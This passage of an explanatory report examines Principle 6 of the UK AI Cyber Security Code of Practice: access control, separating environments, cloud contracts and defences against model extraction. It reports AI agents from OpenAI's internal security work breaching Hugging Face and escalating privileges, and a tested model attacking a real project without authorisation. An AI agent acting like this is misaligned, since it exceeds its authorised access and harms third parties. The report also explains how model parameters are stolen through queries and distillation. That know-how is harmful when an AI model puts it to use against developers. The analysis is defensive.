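# Securing the infrastructure that AI systems are built and run on: Principle 6 of the UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

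## What the infrastructure principle requires, and of whom

In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (the Code), a voluntary set of security rules for organisations that build or run AI systems. Its 13 principles, each with numbered provisions, cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Principle 6, "Secure your infrastructure", has six provisions. It is listed under development, but most of it applies equally to a system already in service.

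Provision 6.1 lists the relevant parts of the infrastructure as APIs, models, data, and training and processing pipelines, although the Code's glossary does not define "infrastructure". An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model and receive its outputs. A pipeline is a series of automated steps that prepare data and train, test and deploy a model. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An intruder who can write to the training data can plant malicious examples that change how the model behaves (data poisoning).

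The Code covers attacks on AI systems, not the harm that AI systems do. DSIT's consultation draft of May 2024, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, excluded both wider safety questions and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". So a company may well fall short of Principle 6 if it lets a criminal copy a model off its servers, but not merely because the model helps a criminal write malware. Some respondents wanted ethics, bias and safety added, but DSIT declined in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), saying that other teams in the department already handled them. The Code applies to every kind of AI, up to the most advanced models. DSIT also tells readers to treat it as an addendum to a separate code on software security, so an organisation that meets only Principle 6 has not covered the basics.

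### Roles, requirements and recommendations

Duties under the Code depend on role. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract. A company that trains a model and then runs it holds both roles. The Code also defines End-users, "Affected entities" and Data Custodians, who control data permissions and the integrity of data. No provision of Principle 6 names any of these three groups.

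The 2024 draft defined Developers only as those who create a model or system. DSIT widened the definition with the words "or adapts" to reflect the open-source market, where many firms take a free model and retrain it on their own data. A firm that does this now has a Developer's duties, even if it thinks of itself as a customer.

The Code does not cover academics who create and test AI systems that are only for research and will not be deployed. A university lab that offered its model to the public as a service would lose this exemption. The draft also excluded vendors that sell models or components but play no part in developing or deploying them. The final text says these vendors are "not likely to be in scope", and DSIT refers them to its codes on software and on cyber governance.

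In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, but DSIT expects organisations that choose to follow it to meet at least the requirements. Five of the six provisions in Principle 6 are requirements.

| Provision | What it involves | Who | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Evaluate how the organisation controls access, and identify suitable measures to secure APIs, models, data and pipelines | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |
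| 6.2 | Apply controls against attacks that come through an API, for example a cap on how fast anyone may query the model | Developers that offer an API to outside customers or collaborators | Requirement |
| 6.3 | Set up dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical separation and only the access each task needs; keep non-public training data inside the training and development environments | Developers | Requirement |
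| 6.4 | Put in place and publish a clear policy on how outsiders can report security flaws | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |
| 6.5 | Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |
| 6.6 | See that contracts with cloud providers support compliance with the provisions above | Developers and System Operators that use cloud services | Recommendation |

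Provision 6.2 applies only when a Developer offers an API to people outside its organisation. An API used only by the organisation's own staff is still covered by 6.1. Provision 6.2 requires nothing of a Developer that publishes its weights for download and runs no API. DSIT acknowledges in general terms that some Developer provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models.

### From the 2023 guidelines to the final text

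DSIT based its draft of the Code on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. DSIT also drew on a risk assessment it had commissioned and a review of recommendations from industry and other governments.

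DSIT took comments on the draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations. It asked whether Principle 6 should be in the Code. Of 102 answers, 87% were yes, 6% no and 7% "don't know". Six opponents and 49 supporters added written comments, most often to propose new provisions or changes to the one on incident plans. The 87% supported the principle as it was worded in May 2024. DSIT then rewrote every provision in it and tested the new wording only with what it calls "close stakeholders" in industry and government.

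Some of the rewriting changed what an organisation has to do. In the draft of 6.1, Developers and System Operators "shall adopt appropriate access controls". In the final version, they "evaluate" their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures". DSIT said it had trimmed the provision to focus on AI, and it did drop an opening clause about essential cyber security practices, but it also changed the verb. On a literal reading, an organisation could satisfy 6.1 with a good written review, without adding any controls. DSIT probably didn't intend this, given the principle's title. Principle 5 partly fills the gap by requiring organisations to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, and Developers to put proportionate protections around weights or training data that could be confidential. An assessor who finds that measures were identified but never implemented should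 also check Principle 5.

Provision 6.2 began as draft provision 4.6, under Principle 4. DSIT moved it, deleted "appropriate" before "controls", and added a sentence explaining why the provision matters for AI. The sentence uses rate limiting as an example, because a cap on queries makes it harder to reverse engineer a model or to poison it quickly. The draft also had a separate recommendation, 4.3, that Developers consider rate limits and cap the computing resources any single input can use. DSIT replaced 4.3 with a provision on human oversight. Rate limits are now an example within a requirement, so a Developer can comply without one if other controls are sufficient, and a rate limit alone does not prove compliance. The Code no longer mentions the cap on resources per input.

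The largest change is in 6.3, which merges three draft provisions:

- Draft 6.2 required Developers and System Operators to create segregated environments "to enforce sensitivity and threat boundaries".
- Draft 6.2.1 extended the duty to the parties then known as Data Controllers, for the storage of critical data such as non-public training data.
- Draft 6.2.2 required Developers to "also create" a segregated environment for research and for the development of production models.

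DSIT merged the draft provisions into 6.3 to avoid repetition, and changed "segregated" to "dedicated" for clarity. The new word makes little difference, because the next sentence of 6.3 calls for technical controls that ensure separation. But 6.3 applies only to Developers, a narrower group than in the draft, and DSIT gave no reason for the change. The final provision still begins "Developers shall also create", with nothing before it for the "also" to refer to. This suggests that DSIT built it on draft 6.2.2 and dropped the wider duties in the merger, possibly by accident. As a result, a hospital that runs a bought-in model on the same machines as its patient records has no duty under 6.3 to separate the two. An assessor who objects has to rely on 6.1 and the data protection provisions of Principle 5.

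The other changes mostly add duties. The draft called for an "effective vulnerability disclosure process", while 6.4 calls for a "clear and accessible" policy, which is easier to check but does less to ensure that anyone acts on the reports. For incidents, the draft called only for a plan to manage them. After feedback, DSIT added the recovery plan and the duty to test and maintain both plans. Provision 6.6 is new. Respondents had pointed out that cloud companies would do much of the practical work of meeting the principle. DSIT responded with a recommendation to those companies' customers, so the responsibility stays with the customers.

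### The European standard

DSIT always intended the Code to be the basis for an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles. To become a full European Standard, a specification needs a further round of comment and a ballot through national standards bodies (in the UK, the British Standards Institution). That round ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 and ended in the adoption of EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

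Provisions 6.1 to 6.6 reappear in ETSI's version as 5.2.2-1 to 5.2.2-6, with only the spelling of "organisation" changed to "organization". The surrounding text differs slightly more. ETSI's definition of a System Operator includes whoever is responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, which could cover a contractor that keeps a system running but did not install it. ETSI also notes that Developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act, and System Operators "deployers". A provision on checking data directs readers to clause 5.2.2 "for relevant provisions for open source", but that clause contains none. The 2024 draft of the Code had the same cross-reference, which DSIT removed from the final version.

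Like the Code, the standard is not law. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as support for the AI Act's cyber security provisions, but names a committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, as responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. Conformity with EN 304 223 is therefore weak evidence of compliance with the Act. The standard is more likely to become binding through contracts. Hall's post for DSIT, *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, suggests that organisations cite it in procurement and supplier requirements. A supplier that signs a contract with such requirements is bound by them, whatever the Code's status.

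### Judging compliance today

When DSIT published the Code, it promised on the introductory web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), to update the text to mirror the ETSI standard. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come "soon", but as of May 2026 DSIT's page still showed no change since 31 January 2025. In July 2026 the government's cyber security team moved from DSIT to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), so any update will probably come from there. The delay hardly matters for Principle 6, because the two texts agree on it. An assessor can work from the European Standard, give the UK Code's numbering beside the standard's, and state which version the finding is based on.

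The lack of an agreed test is a bigger problem. EN 304 223 refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against its provisions. In January 2026, techUK described that document as still in development, and it is unclear whether ETSI has published it since. Hall calls the requirements "clear, testable", which is fair for some of them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a disclosure policy or has a record of testing its recovery plan. But 6.1 requires "appropriate measures" and 6.2 requires controls that "mitigate" attacks, with no threshold for either, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same API.

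The best substitute is the threat analysis that provision 3.1 of the Code already requires of Developers and System Operators. An assessor can ask whether the measures under 6.1 and 6.2 address the threats the organisation identified, and can record the criteria used. The assessor first needs to establish the organisation's role, because 6.2 and 6.3 apply only to Developers. Parliament may eventually add firmer duties. In October 2026 the government announced that it would consider AI protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The announcement does not mention the Code.

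For examples of suitable measures, the main official source is the implementation guide published with the Code. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, after respondents asked for more detail, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. ETSI has its own edition, TR 104 128. The guide gives example measures for each provision in four scenarios, three of which involve a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots:

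- **Chatbot app.** A company uses an LLM to deal with its customers, or a hospital uses one to give health advice and schedule appointments. If the organisation only deploys someone else's model, it is a System Operator, and 6.2 and 6.3 fall on the supplier. If it retrains the model, they can fall on the organisation too.
- **Fraud detection.** A mid-size software company runs a machine-learning system that picks out fraud. If it trains the system on private transaction records, the rule in 6.3 on where training data may be kept applies directly.
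- **LLM provider.** A technology company offers a new model that generates text, audio and images. If it builds the model, runs it and sells access through an API, all six provisions apply.
- **Open-access LLM.** A law firm combines a freely available model with its confidential casework to speed up legal research. If it tunes the model on the case files, it is a Developer and 6.3 applies. If the model merely looks the files up when a lawyer asks a question, the firm may be only a System Operator, with the same secrets at stake and no duty under 6.3.

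## Controlling access and separating environments

Provisions 6.1, 6.3 and 6.6 are easiest to apply in that order. An organisation first decides who and what may access its AI system, then separates development from production (the live service), and finally gets its cloud provider to commit to the same arrangements.

### Who can reach what

Work on 6.1 starts with a list of everything that someone could read, copy or change. The asset inventory that provision 5.1 requires is a good starting point. For each AI system, the list should include:

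- the APIs through which people and programs query the model, and the keys that open them
- every copy of the weights, including unfinished versions saved during training
- training and test data, and any documents the system looks up while it runs
- the system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions) and other configuration
- the pipelines, and the accounts they run under

Permissions on a central store of model weights do not protect copies kept elsewhere, which are easy to overlook. AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

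The next step is to decide which roles can access which assets. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job rather than a named person, so someone who changes jobs loses the old permissions. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos recommends this for all four scenarios, together with least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. In the fraud-detection scenario, data scientists can access the training data and machine-learning engineers can tune the model. These limits apply whether someone logs in by hand or connects through a program.

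The headcounts in the table below are invented for illustration. The company starts with one shared cloud account, where all 24 accounts can open both the training data and the weights.

| Role | Accounts | Training data, before | Training data, after | Weights, before | Weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 4 | 4 | 4 (read only) | 4 | 0 |
| ML engineers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
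| Software developers | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Administrators | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Training pipeline | 1 | 1 | 1 (read only) | 1 | 1 (saves new versions) |
| Deployment pipeline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (reads approved versions) |
| Live fraud-scoring service | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (reads the current version) |
| **Total** | **24** | **24** | **5** | **24** | **6** |

Everyone can still do their work with restricted access. An ML engineer can start a tuning run without opening the data, because the training pipeline reads it. Data scientists can test the model by querying it, which doesn't require access to the weights.

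The "after" totals are correct only if nobody can bypass the access restrictions. A developer who can edit the training pipeline's code can make it copy the data somewhere else, and administrators can usually grant themselves any permission. If all 12 developers and both administrators can get access in these ways, 19 accounts can still reach the training data, not five. The remedy is to have a second person approve each change to pipeline code and each grant of emergency access. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* recommends such two-person controls "where necessary", along with logging and monitoring of access to the development environment.

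An assessor should compare the table with the list of permissions actually in force, which the cloud account can produce, and treat any difference as a finding. Alerts matter too, and Sotiropoulos suggests them for unusual access to training data, unusually large downloads, and any change to a model or dataset outside the normal process.

### Accounts that belong to pipelines

Pipeline accounts need at least as much scrutiny as staff accounts. A pipeline usually can't confirm a login on a phone as a person can, so a stolen key or token may be all an intruder needs. Each pipeline should therefore have its own account, with narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. A single shared account is simpler to run, but an intruder who compromises one pipeline then gets the access of all of them, and investigators can't tell from the logs which pipeline did what.

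*Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a breach that began in the dataset-processing pipeline of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws and run code on one of the pipeline's machines. It then took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) over a weekend. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* puts the time it took to gain administrator rights across multiple clusters at under 13 hours. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

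Provision 6.1 would have applied, because it names processing pipelines. Access control couldn't have prevented the first step, which exploited software flaws. But credentials that one processing machine could reach seem to have given access to other clusters, and credentials with narrower permissions would probably have contained the damage. In response, Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on what its clusters will run.

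### Separating development from production

Sotiropoulos interprets the dedicated environments in provision 6.3 as separate environments for development, testing and production. Organisations commonly separate them in three ways, which they can combine.

Separate cloud accounts are usually the best default. Each has its own users, permissions and keys, so a mistake in the development account rarely exposes production. The separation is also easy to check, because a tester can log in to one account and try to open the other's data. Separate accounts take more work to administer, and the benefit disappears if the same administrator password opens both.

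Separate networks control which machines can connect to each other. They suit an organisation that runs its own servers, or one whose environments must exchange some data through a known route. A network boundary doesn't limit what a user with a valid credential can do once inside, so it works better as a second layer of protection than as the only one.

Containers package a program with its own files and settings but share the host machine's operating system. They are cheap and quick to set up, and Sotiropoulos suggests them for the small organisation in the open-access scenario. They are the weakest of the three boundaries because a flaw in the shared system can let a program escape. In March 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break out of containers. A firm that relies on containers for confidential data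 should at least keep production on separate machines.

Development needs strong controls of its own. The agents that entered Hugging Face came from internal cybersecurity work at OpenAI. According to Willison, OpenAI began investigating a privilege escalation inside its own systems on 19 July and realised only the next day that it was part of the same incident as the Hugging Face breach.

The Code does not cover the harm that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but 6.3 applies to the escalation inside OpenAI because it requires least privilege in development environments. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. It plans to add network and access protections across its research systems, confine running code more tightly and run automated security tests regularly. The NCSC had already warned that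 starting work in a less secure research environment can create vulnerabilities that are hard to remove later.

A test environment must also limit what an AI agent can reach outside it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examines a July test in which a model attacked a real software project without authorisation.

### Moving a model into production

Once the environments are separate, a model needs a controlled way across. The usual mechanism is a model registry, a store that records each version and its history. In the fraud-detection scenario, promotion could work like this:

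1. The training pipeline saves a candidate model to the registry, with a record of the data and code that produced it and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Automated tests check its accuracy and security.
3. A named person who did not train the model approves or rejects it.
4. The deployment pipeline copies the approved version into production, where the service checks the hash before loading it.

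No one needs direct write access to production. An organisation could release routine updates automatically once they pass the tests, which is faster, but a person should probably still approve any model trained on new confidential data. The NCSC points to Bailo, a free framework from the intelligence agency GCHQ for storing models alongside structured descriptions of them. A small firm may manage with ordinary version-control software if it records who changed what and allows a review before each change.

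To check the process, an assessor can pick a model in production and ask for its approval record. If the model's hash matches no approved version, someone has bypassed the registry.

### Where confidential data may be kept

Ordinary software practice keeps live customer data out of development, where more people have access and controls are often looser. Provision 6.3 keeps non-public training data out of production, which seems to be the opposite restriction. In the fraud-detection scenario, Sotiropoulos recommends both, keeping sensitive training data out of production and using either anonymised transactions or synthetic ones, generated to resemble real data, in development.

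Both rules are easy to follow if the model can learn enough from anonymised or synthetic records, because real customer data then never enters development, but it is doubtful that a fraud model can. Anonymising a transaction may remove the account links and exact times that reveal a pattern. Synthetic data reflects only what the generating program captured from the original, and the NCSC cautions that one common technique can amplify statistical patterns in the source data. The synthetic records may therefore omit rare kinds of fraud.

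When the model needs real records, it is better to split development into two environments. Programmers write and test code in a general development environment with synthetic records. The real training set stays in a restricted training environment, where only the pipeline and a few data scientists can read it. The wording of 6.3 allows this, since it refers to "training and development environments".

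Some systems still don't fit 6.3 neatly. The fraud company's production database holds last month's transactions because customers need their statements, and the same transactions will be in next month's training set. Read literally, 6.3 would require the company to delete them from production. It is more sensible to apply the rule only to the copy that the company assembles and labels for training, and not to the original business records. An assessor who takes this view should record it, because the Code doesn't state it explicitly.

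A model that keeps learning from live data is harder to accommodate. The company can send the data one way into the training environment, retrain the model there and promote the new version through the registry, but updates will be slower. If the model has to learn where it runs, the company can't comply with that sentence of 6.3.

Chatbots that look up confidential documents reverse the arrangement, because they need those documents in production. A law firm's chatbot, for example, can search case files only if they are there. Provision 6.3 allows this as long as the firm never trains the model on the files. For chatbots, Sotiropoulos recommends using synthetic documents in development and testing, with a different API endpoint for each environment. He also restricts access to the embeddings, the numerical versions of the documents that make them searchable. The firm should have the chatbot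 search with the permissions of whoever is asking. Otherwise, a lawyer barred from a case could use the chatbot to read about it.

If the firm also tunes the model on those case files, they become non-public training data, which 6.3 keeps out of production, but the chatbot still has to look them up there. The firm could avoid this conflict by tuning on other material or relying on lookup alone. Otherwise, it should record that it departs from 6.3 and explain how it protects the production copy.

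### Training data inside the model

Even when environments are separate, training data can leak through the model, because the model itself moves into production. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone who queries it in production may be able to extract them, which the NCSC calls "model inversion". The NCSC warns that memorisation is more likely when a model has too much capacity for its dataset, that is, when it can represent far more complexity than the data contains. That warning matters for a small firm that tunes a very large model on a few thousand case files, because the firm could fully satisfy 6.3 and still leak the files through its chatbot.

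The Code addresses this outside Principle 6, mostly as a recommendation. In provision 9.4, DSIT says Developers "should" evaluate a model's outputs to ensure that users can't reverse engineer the training data. Principle 5 requires confidential training data and weights to be protected, but only in general terms.

The registry is a good place for the check. Before approving a model, the Developer can give it the opening words of confidential records and compare its continuations with the originals. A match is a reason to reject the version, but finding none is weaker evidence because another prompt might still succeed. Removing names, account numbers and other unneeded details before training is safer. A smaller model may also help. One way to make one is "pruning", which cuts unnecessary parts from a trained model, but the NCSC notes that it can reduce performance and that most of the work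 on it is academic.

Because a model can memorise its training data, the weights are confidential if the data is. The six accounts in the access table that can reach the weights therefore need to be controlled as carefully as the five that can reach the data. Publishing the tuned model for download would remove both limits on access.

### Cloud contracts

Much of this runs on computers that belong to someone else, so the cloud contracts in 6.6 matter. Sotiropoulos wants them to state who is responsible for what, and to cover data protection, access controls, incident response and audit. For the arrangements described above, a customer should look for terms on:

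- which of the provider's staff can reach the customer's data and weights, and whether the customer can see a log of it
- how the provider separates one customer's data and processing from another's
- how long the provider keeps prompts and outputs, and how much of them it logs
- whether the provider may train its own models on the customer's data
- how soon the provider reports a breach

A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one normally has to accept the standard contract or find another provider. In Sotiropoulos's chatbot scenario, the model provider refuses to put such requirements in the contract, so the developers switch to one whose terms cover encryption, data isolation, retention and limited logging, and ban retraining on customer data. He suggests only that the fraud-detection company review and validate its provider's documentation. That is more realistic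 for a mid-size firm, but it leaves the firm exposed if the provider later changes its practices.

Provision 6.6 is only a recommendation, but under provision 2.7 DSIT requires Developers and System Operators to carry out due diligence on any external provider they choose to work with. An organisation will struggle to show that it did this for its cloud provider if it has never read the contract.

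A customer with a good contract can still get its own settings wrong. For example, it may leave its training data open to all its staff, even if the provider isolates customers from each other perfectly. Regular configuration checks therefore have to cover the customer's settings. AI can help with these checks. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform.

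### Stricter schemes

Principle 6 is a baseline and doesn't specify how capable an attacker the measures should withstand. The best-known scheme for protecting the weights of the most advanced models starts from that question. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the scheme in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company a co-author runs, counts 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

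The report then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security* describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as the level for a developer that is a priority target of a state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has begun to turn the top level into requirements for data centres. It aims for a system that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

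A fraud-detection company has little need for SL5, but it can apply the same method by recording under 6.1 which attackers its controls are meant to stop. That would give an assessor a more specific standard to test than "appropriate measures". A frontier developer's compliance with Principle 6 is little evidence that its weights are safe from a state attacker.

Controls on files also do not protect everything of value. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind advanced models, with 44 ways to attack and five levels of its own. Some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which permissions tables and separate cloud accounts do not prevent.

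ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) is a stricter scheme, written for platform designers and far more specific than Principle 6. ETSI (2026) announced it in June as a security baseline for the computing platforms on which organisations train and run models. It prohibits remote access by accounts with unlimited ("root") privileges and requires manufacturers to disable external physical interfaces such as debugging ports. When customers share an AI chip, none may use the computing or storage resources allocated to another, and the platform should preferably enforce this in hardware.

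These clauses are useful for 6.6, because a customer can ask a cloud provider whether it meets them instead of asking whether its isolation is adequate. An annex links the clauses on access control and chip isolation to 6.1 and 6.3, which it cites by their European numbers. The annex treats the platform as a System Operator, although 6.3 binds only Developers. A compliant platform can therefore help a Developer show that it meets 6.3, but isn't enough on its own, because the platform separates customers from each other and the Developer still has to separate its own development and production environments.

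## Protecting a model from being copied through its API

An attacker who can't access a model's weights may still copy the model by querying it and using the answers. Sotiropoulos's definition of this attack, called model extraction, covers both recreating a model and approximating one. An attacker can recreate a model by calculating the parameters it learned in training, or approximate it by training a new model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Provision 6.2 gives rate limiting as its example control, but a rate limit alone does little against either method.

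### Calculating the parameters

The simplest models are the easiest to copy exactly. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

With d inputs, the model has d weights and a constant, b, so the attacker has d + 1 numbers to find. Setting every input to zero gives a score of b. Setting the first input to 1 and the rest to zero gives b + w₁, and subtracting b gives the first weight, w₁. Finding every weight this way takes one query per input, so with the all-zero query the attacker needs d + 1 queries.

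Suppose a linear fraud model with two inputs returns 0.1 for (0, 0), 0.4 for (1, 0) and 0.3 for (0, 1). An attacker can work out by subtraction that the constant is 0.1 and the weights are 0.3 and 0.2, and can then score any transaction without the API. A model with 20 inputs needs 21 queries, so a limit of 60 requests a minute would not delay the attacker. If the API returns only "accept" or "review", the attacker has to estimate the weights from many answers, because each one reveals less.

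Large language models have billions of parameters and many non-linear layers, and nobody has published a comparable shortcut for copying a whole one. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of commercial models. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the scores can vary in only h independent ways. By collecting more than h full sets of scores, the researchers could work out h and then the layer's weights, apart from an unknown mixing of the h numbers.

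Researchers extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with queries that cost under $20 per model, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The direct loss was small because the final layer is useless as a model by itself. The attack relied on customers being able to see token probabilities while adjusting the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and restricting that combination makes the attack much more expensive.

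### Distillation

To distil a model, a copier writes a large set of prompts, collects the model's answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student has different weights, but it can approach the original's performance on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distilling another company's model without permission is model extraction.

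The most valuable output for someone copying a model is often its reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. Several providers now hide or summarise this text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active from early July 2026, that extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating interactions with the models. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or compromise a database, so tighter permissions on stored files would not have stopped them.

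### What a rate limit can do

The most that a copier can collect under a rate limit is:

accounts × requests per account per day × days

The Code doesn't specify a number for the rate limit, and Sotiropoulos leaves it as "X requests per minute per user". The campaigns that Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported in 2026 give some idea of what X would have to be.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account over the whole period. Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much higher count for Alibaba, over 151 million between May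 and July, and described further campaigns. The table uses the cases for which Anthropic gave both the number of accounts and the number of days, and counts each exchange as one request.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
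| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that all the exchanges came from the 273 accounts.

A limit of 60 requests a minute per account allows 86,400 a day. On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account used about 1% of that. At the full rate, 35 accounts could have sent that day's 3 million requests, so the limit would have barely constrained an operator with thousands of accounts.

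These averages don't show how much the heaviest accounts sent. If 250 of the 25,000 accounts in the April to June campaign had sent half the traffic, each would have averaged 1,280 requests a day, still far below the limit. Some accounts may have exceeded 60 requests in a single minute, but their operator could have slowed them down.

A per-account limit on requests that was low enough to hinder copying would stop ordinary customers first. A shop whose chatbot serves 500 people a day, with four messages each, sends 2,000 requests through one account. A cap of 100 a day would cut the shop off early in the morning. Anthropic found one proxy network, a service that resells access through accounts it controls, running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Under the same cap, that network could still collect 2 million answers a day.

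Rate limits are still worth having because they reduce the damage that faulty programs and stolen keys can do. They also force anyone copying a model at scale to open more accounts, which gives the Developer more chances to notice the copying.

### Controls on accounts and behaviour

Identity checks make each extra account harder to open. After the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require users to verify their identity when it saw signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. But someone copying a model with a stolen key looks like the customer who owns the key. In a separate criminal case, an attacker used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, according to Anthropic. Making keys expire and alerting customers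 to unusual use reduce this risk.

Linking related accounts does more to strengthen a rate limit. The DeepSeek accounts in the February report shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Once a Developer has linked such accounts, it can apply a single limit to the whole group. At 60 requests a minute, 3 million exchanges would then take 35 days instead of one.

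Bans also work better on groups of accounts than on single accounts, but the effect doesn't always last. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of these accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared network is weak evidence that the accounts belong to one company.

Behavioural detection examines the requests that accounts send. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for careful data analysis across hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set, although one such request is unremarkable. Anthropic looks for high volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive structure and content that is especially useful for training. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its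 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Copying is probably harder to detect when the prompts come from real users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Those requests sometimes included confidential data and live passwords. A System Operator that had bought either service could therefore have sent its secrets to a company it had no contract with, which is a good reason to take the supplier checks in provision 2.7 seriously.

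A small Developer can start without Anthropic's tools. For example, a fraud-detection company could flag any account that changes one input at a time while holding the others fixed, since real transactions rarely follow that pattern.

### Returning less information

A Developer can also make each answer less useful to someone trying to copy the model. For example, a fraud model could return a risk band instead of an exact score. Customers could then no longer set their own fine thresholds, so the Developer should first find out how many do.

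The developer of a language model mainly has to decide how much of the model's reasoning to show. Anthropic trained student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student scored 80.4% when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8% when trained on only summaries. The student trained on summaries was therefore a worse copy, but still quite capable.

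The gap may also shrink if the copier trains the student further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem effective straight after distillation fail after such training. OpenAI's results are a little more encouraging. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that after a light round of this training, OpenAI's students that had learned from exact reasoning still outperformed those that had learned from summaries.

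O'Shei, a software blogger, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it. When an AI agent works unattended, its reasoning is often the first sign that it has gone wrong, so hiding the text can leave a faulty process running for longer. This is a security risk for a System Operator. A Developer that hides reasoning could partly compensate by giving customers a detailed log of the agent's actions, which is less useful than the reasoning for training a copy.

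### Results from October and November 2026

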